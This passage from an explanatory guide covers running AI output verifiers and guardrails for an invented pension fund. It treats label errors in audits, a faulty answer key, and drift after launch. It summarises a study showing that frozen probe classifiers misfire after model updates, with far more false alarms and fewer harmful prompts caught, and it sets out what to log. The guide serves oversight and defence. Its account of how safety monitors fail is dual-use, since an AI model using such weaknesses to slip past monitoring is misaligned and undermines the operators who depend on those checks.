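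Small labelling errors distort the estimate of misses most among passes, where real violations are rare. If the fund's reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of the acceptable answers they read, a sample of 2,000 passes will contain about two false violations as well as the two real ones, and the estimated number of misses will double. A specialist should confirm every violation found among the passes. This removes false violations but doesn't reveal real ones that reviewers overlooked, so the fund should also slip in some answers with known errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

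Ahuja's faulty answer key shows how hard a wrong label can be to notice. One of his tasks was to classify clients of financial firms under EU rules. In one case, the client's figures fell below every legal size threshold, but the key treated them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key.

Ahuja had expected artificial documents to prevent this, because his program chose the figures first and then wrote the documents around them. He had also calculated every statistic twice, with two separate programs, but this tested the arithmetic and not the key. He found the error only because a result looked implausible. He now derives the keys a second time from the finished documents where a program can do so, but he has no such check for keys that depend on legal judgement.

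The fund's rule on personal advice also depends on judgement. When the verifier's verdict differs from the label, a third person should check the rule and the source instead of assuming the label is right. Rereading some cases where the two match is also worthwhile, especially if the verifier's score looks too good.

### What can change after launch

A verifier that works in January can get worse without anyone changing its code.

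| Change | Example in the invented fund | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | A law introduces a new kind of partial pension | The verifier has no examples of correct answers |
| New user behaviour | Members start pasting in letters from other providers | Harmless answers contain other companies' names and figures |
| New policy | "Many members wait until 65" becomes acceptable | Old labels no longer match the rule |
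| New model version | The supplier updates the model behind the verifier | Scores shift against a fixed threshold |

A regular audit can detect any of these, but slowly. If the fund's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, a weekly sample of 2,000 passes would contain about four violations instead of two, which could easily be chance. After eight weeks, the total would be about 33 instead of 16, a clear difference.

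An operator can detect some changes much sooner with a fixed set of labelled answers. The fund could run its verifier on the same 1,000 answers every night. Any change in the verdicts means the verifier has changed. If the verdicts stay the same while the audit results get worse, the answers or the questions have probably changed. The fund needs to add examples when members raise new subjects and update the labels when the policy changes, because a verifier can score perfectly on an outdated set and still misjudge current answers.

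A sudden rise in measured violations also needs checking before anyone acts on it. At Pinterest, staff first run the judge again on the same sample and send specialists the cases that most influence the estimate. If the judge is at fault, they measure its error rates again and correct the figures for the affected days.

### A frozen classifier on an updated model

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a model update affects a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the underlying model and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The main experiment covered 16 updates of public models, two of which were tested on a second dataset, making 18 combinations of update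 and dataset.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical update | Base model to a version that follows instructions | One instruction-following version to the next |
| False alarms at least doubled | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| False alarms at least halved | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Smaller change | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

In the worst case, an update of Mistral-7B raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The invented fund would then get about 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. In the one combination where false alarms fell by at least half, the probe also caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%.

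Despite these changes, the usual measure of a classifier's quality across all thresholds moved by at most 0.0058, because it depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but many harmless prompts cross the threshold. In all ten combinations where false alarms doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so an operator who tracked only the number caught would have seen an improvement.

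The second group is probably closer to what most operators face, since few would deploy a base model and then switch to its instruction-following version. But the difference between the groups doesn't show that such updates are safer, because the researchers also formatted the prompts differently. They defined "doubled" and "halved" after seeing the first results. All the models were small, with up to 9 billion parameters, and the probes judged users' prompts, not answers. Updating the assistant's model would not change a separate guard model that reads text, though it might change the answers the guard model reads. An update to the guard model by its own supplier would pose a similar risk.

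The remedy takes little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In the first group, this returned the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target, without any new labels. The reset doesn't necessarily restore the catch rate. In the worst case above, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. The fund should therefore store the full text of both violating and acceptable answers, and run both through any new version before members use it. Stored scores aren't enough, because scores from the old model can't be used to test a new one.

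### What to log

Suppose a member complains in November that the assistant gave her the wrong retirement age in March. By then, the fund may have changed its rulebook, policy, assistant and verifier. To find out why the verifier passed the answer, staff need a record from the day the assistant gave it.

| What to record | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
| Question, answer, retrieved passages, tool results and login | Judge the case on the same information |
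| Versions of the assistant, verifier, policy and prompt | Find other answers with the same fault |
| Score, threshold, verdict and reason | Work out what another threshold would have done |
| The guardrail's action and the time | Establish what the member saw |
| The reviewer's verdict, and whether the verifier's was visible | Separate independent judgements from confirmations |
| The source of each label and the audit probability | Weight the answer correctly in later estimates |

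Gao and colleagues' system stores most of the items in the last four rows. Operators can easily forget to record the audit probability, which is hard to reconstruct later. If the fund samples 10% of flags in one month and 50% in the next but records only the labels, nobody can combine the two months into a sound estimate.

The fund needs to store each verdict because rerunning the verifier on stored inputs may not reproduce it. A judge model can give a different verdict on an identical prompt, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. These logs also contain members' personal data, so the fund has to restrict who can read them and set a deletion date, which should fall after the deadline for complaints.
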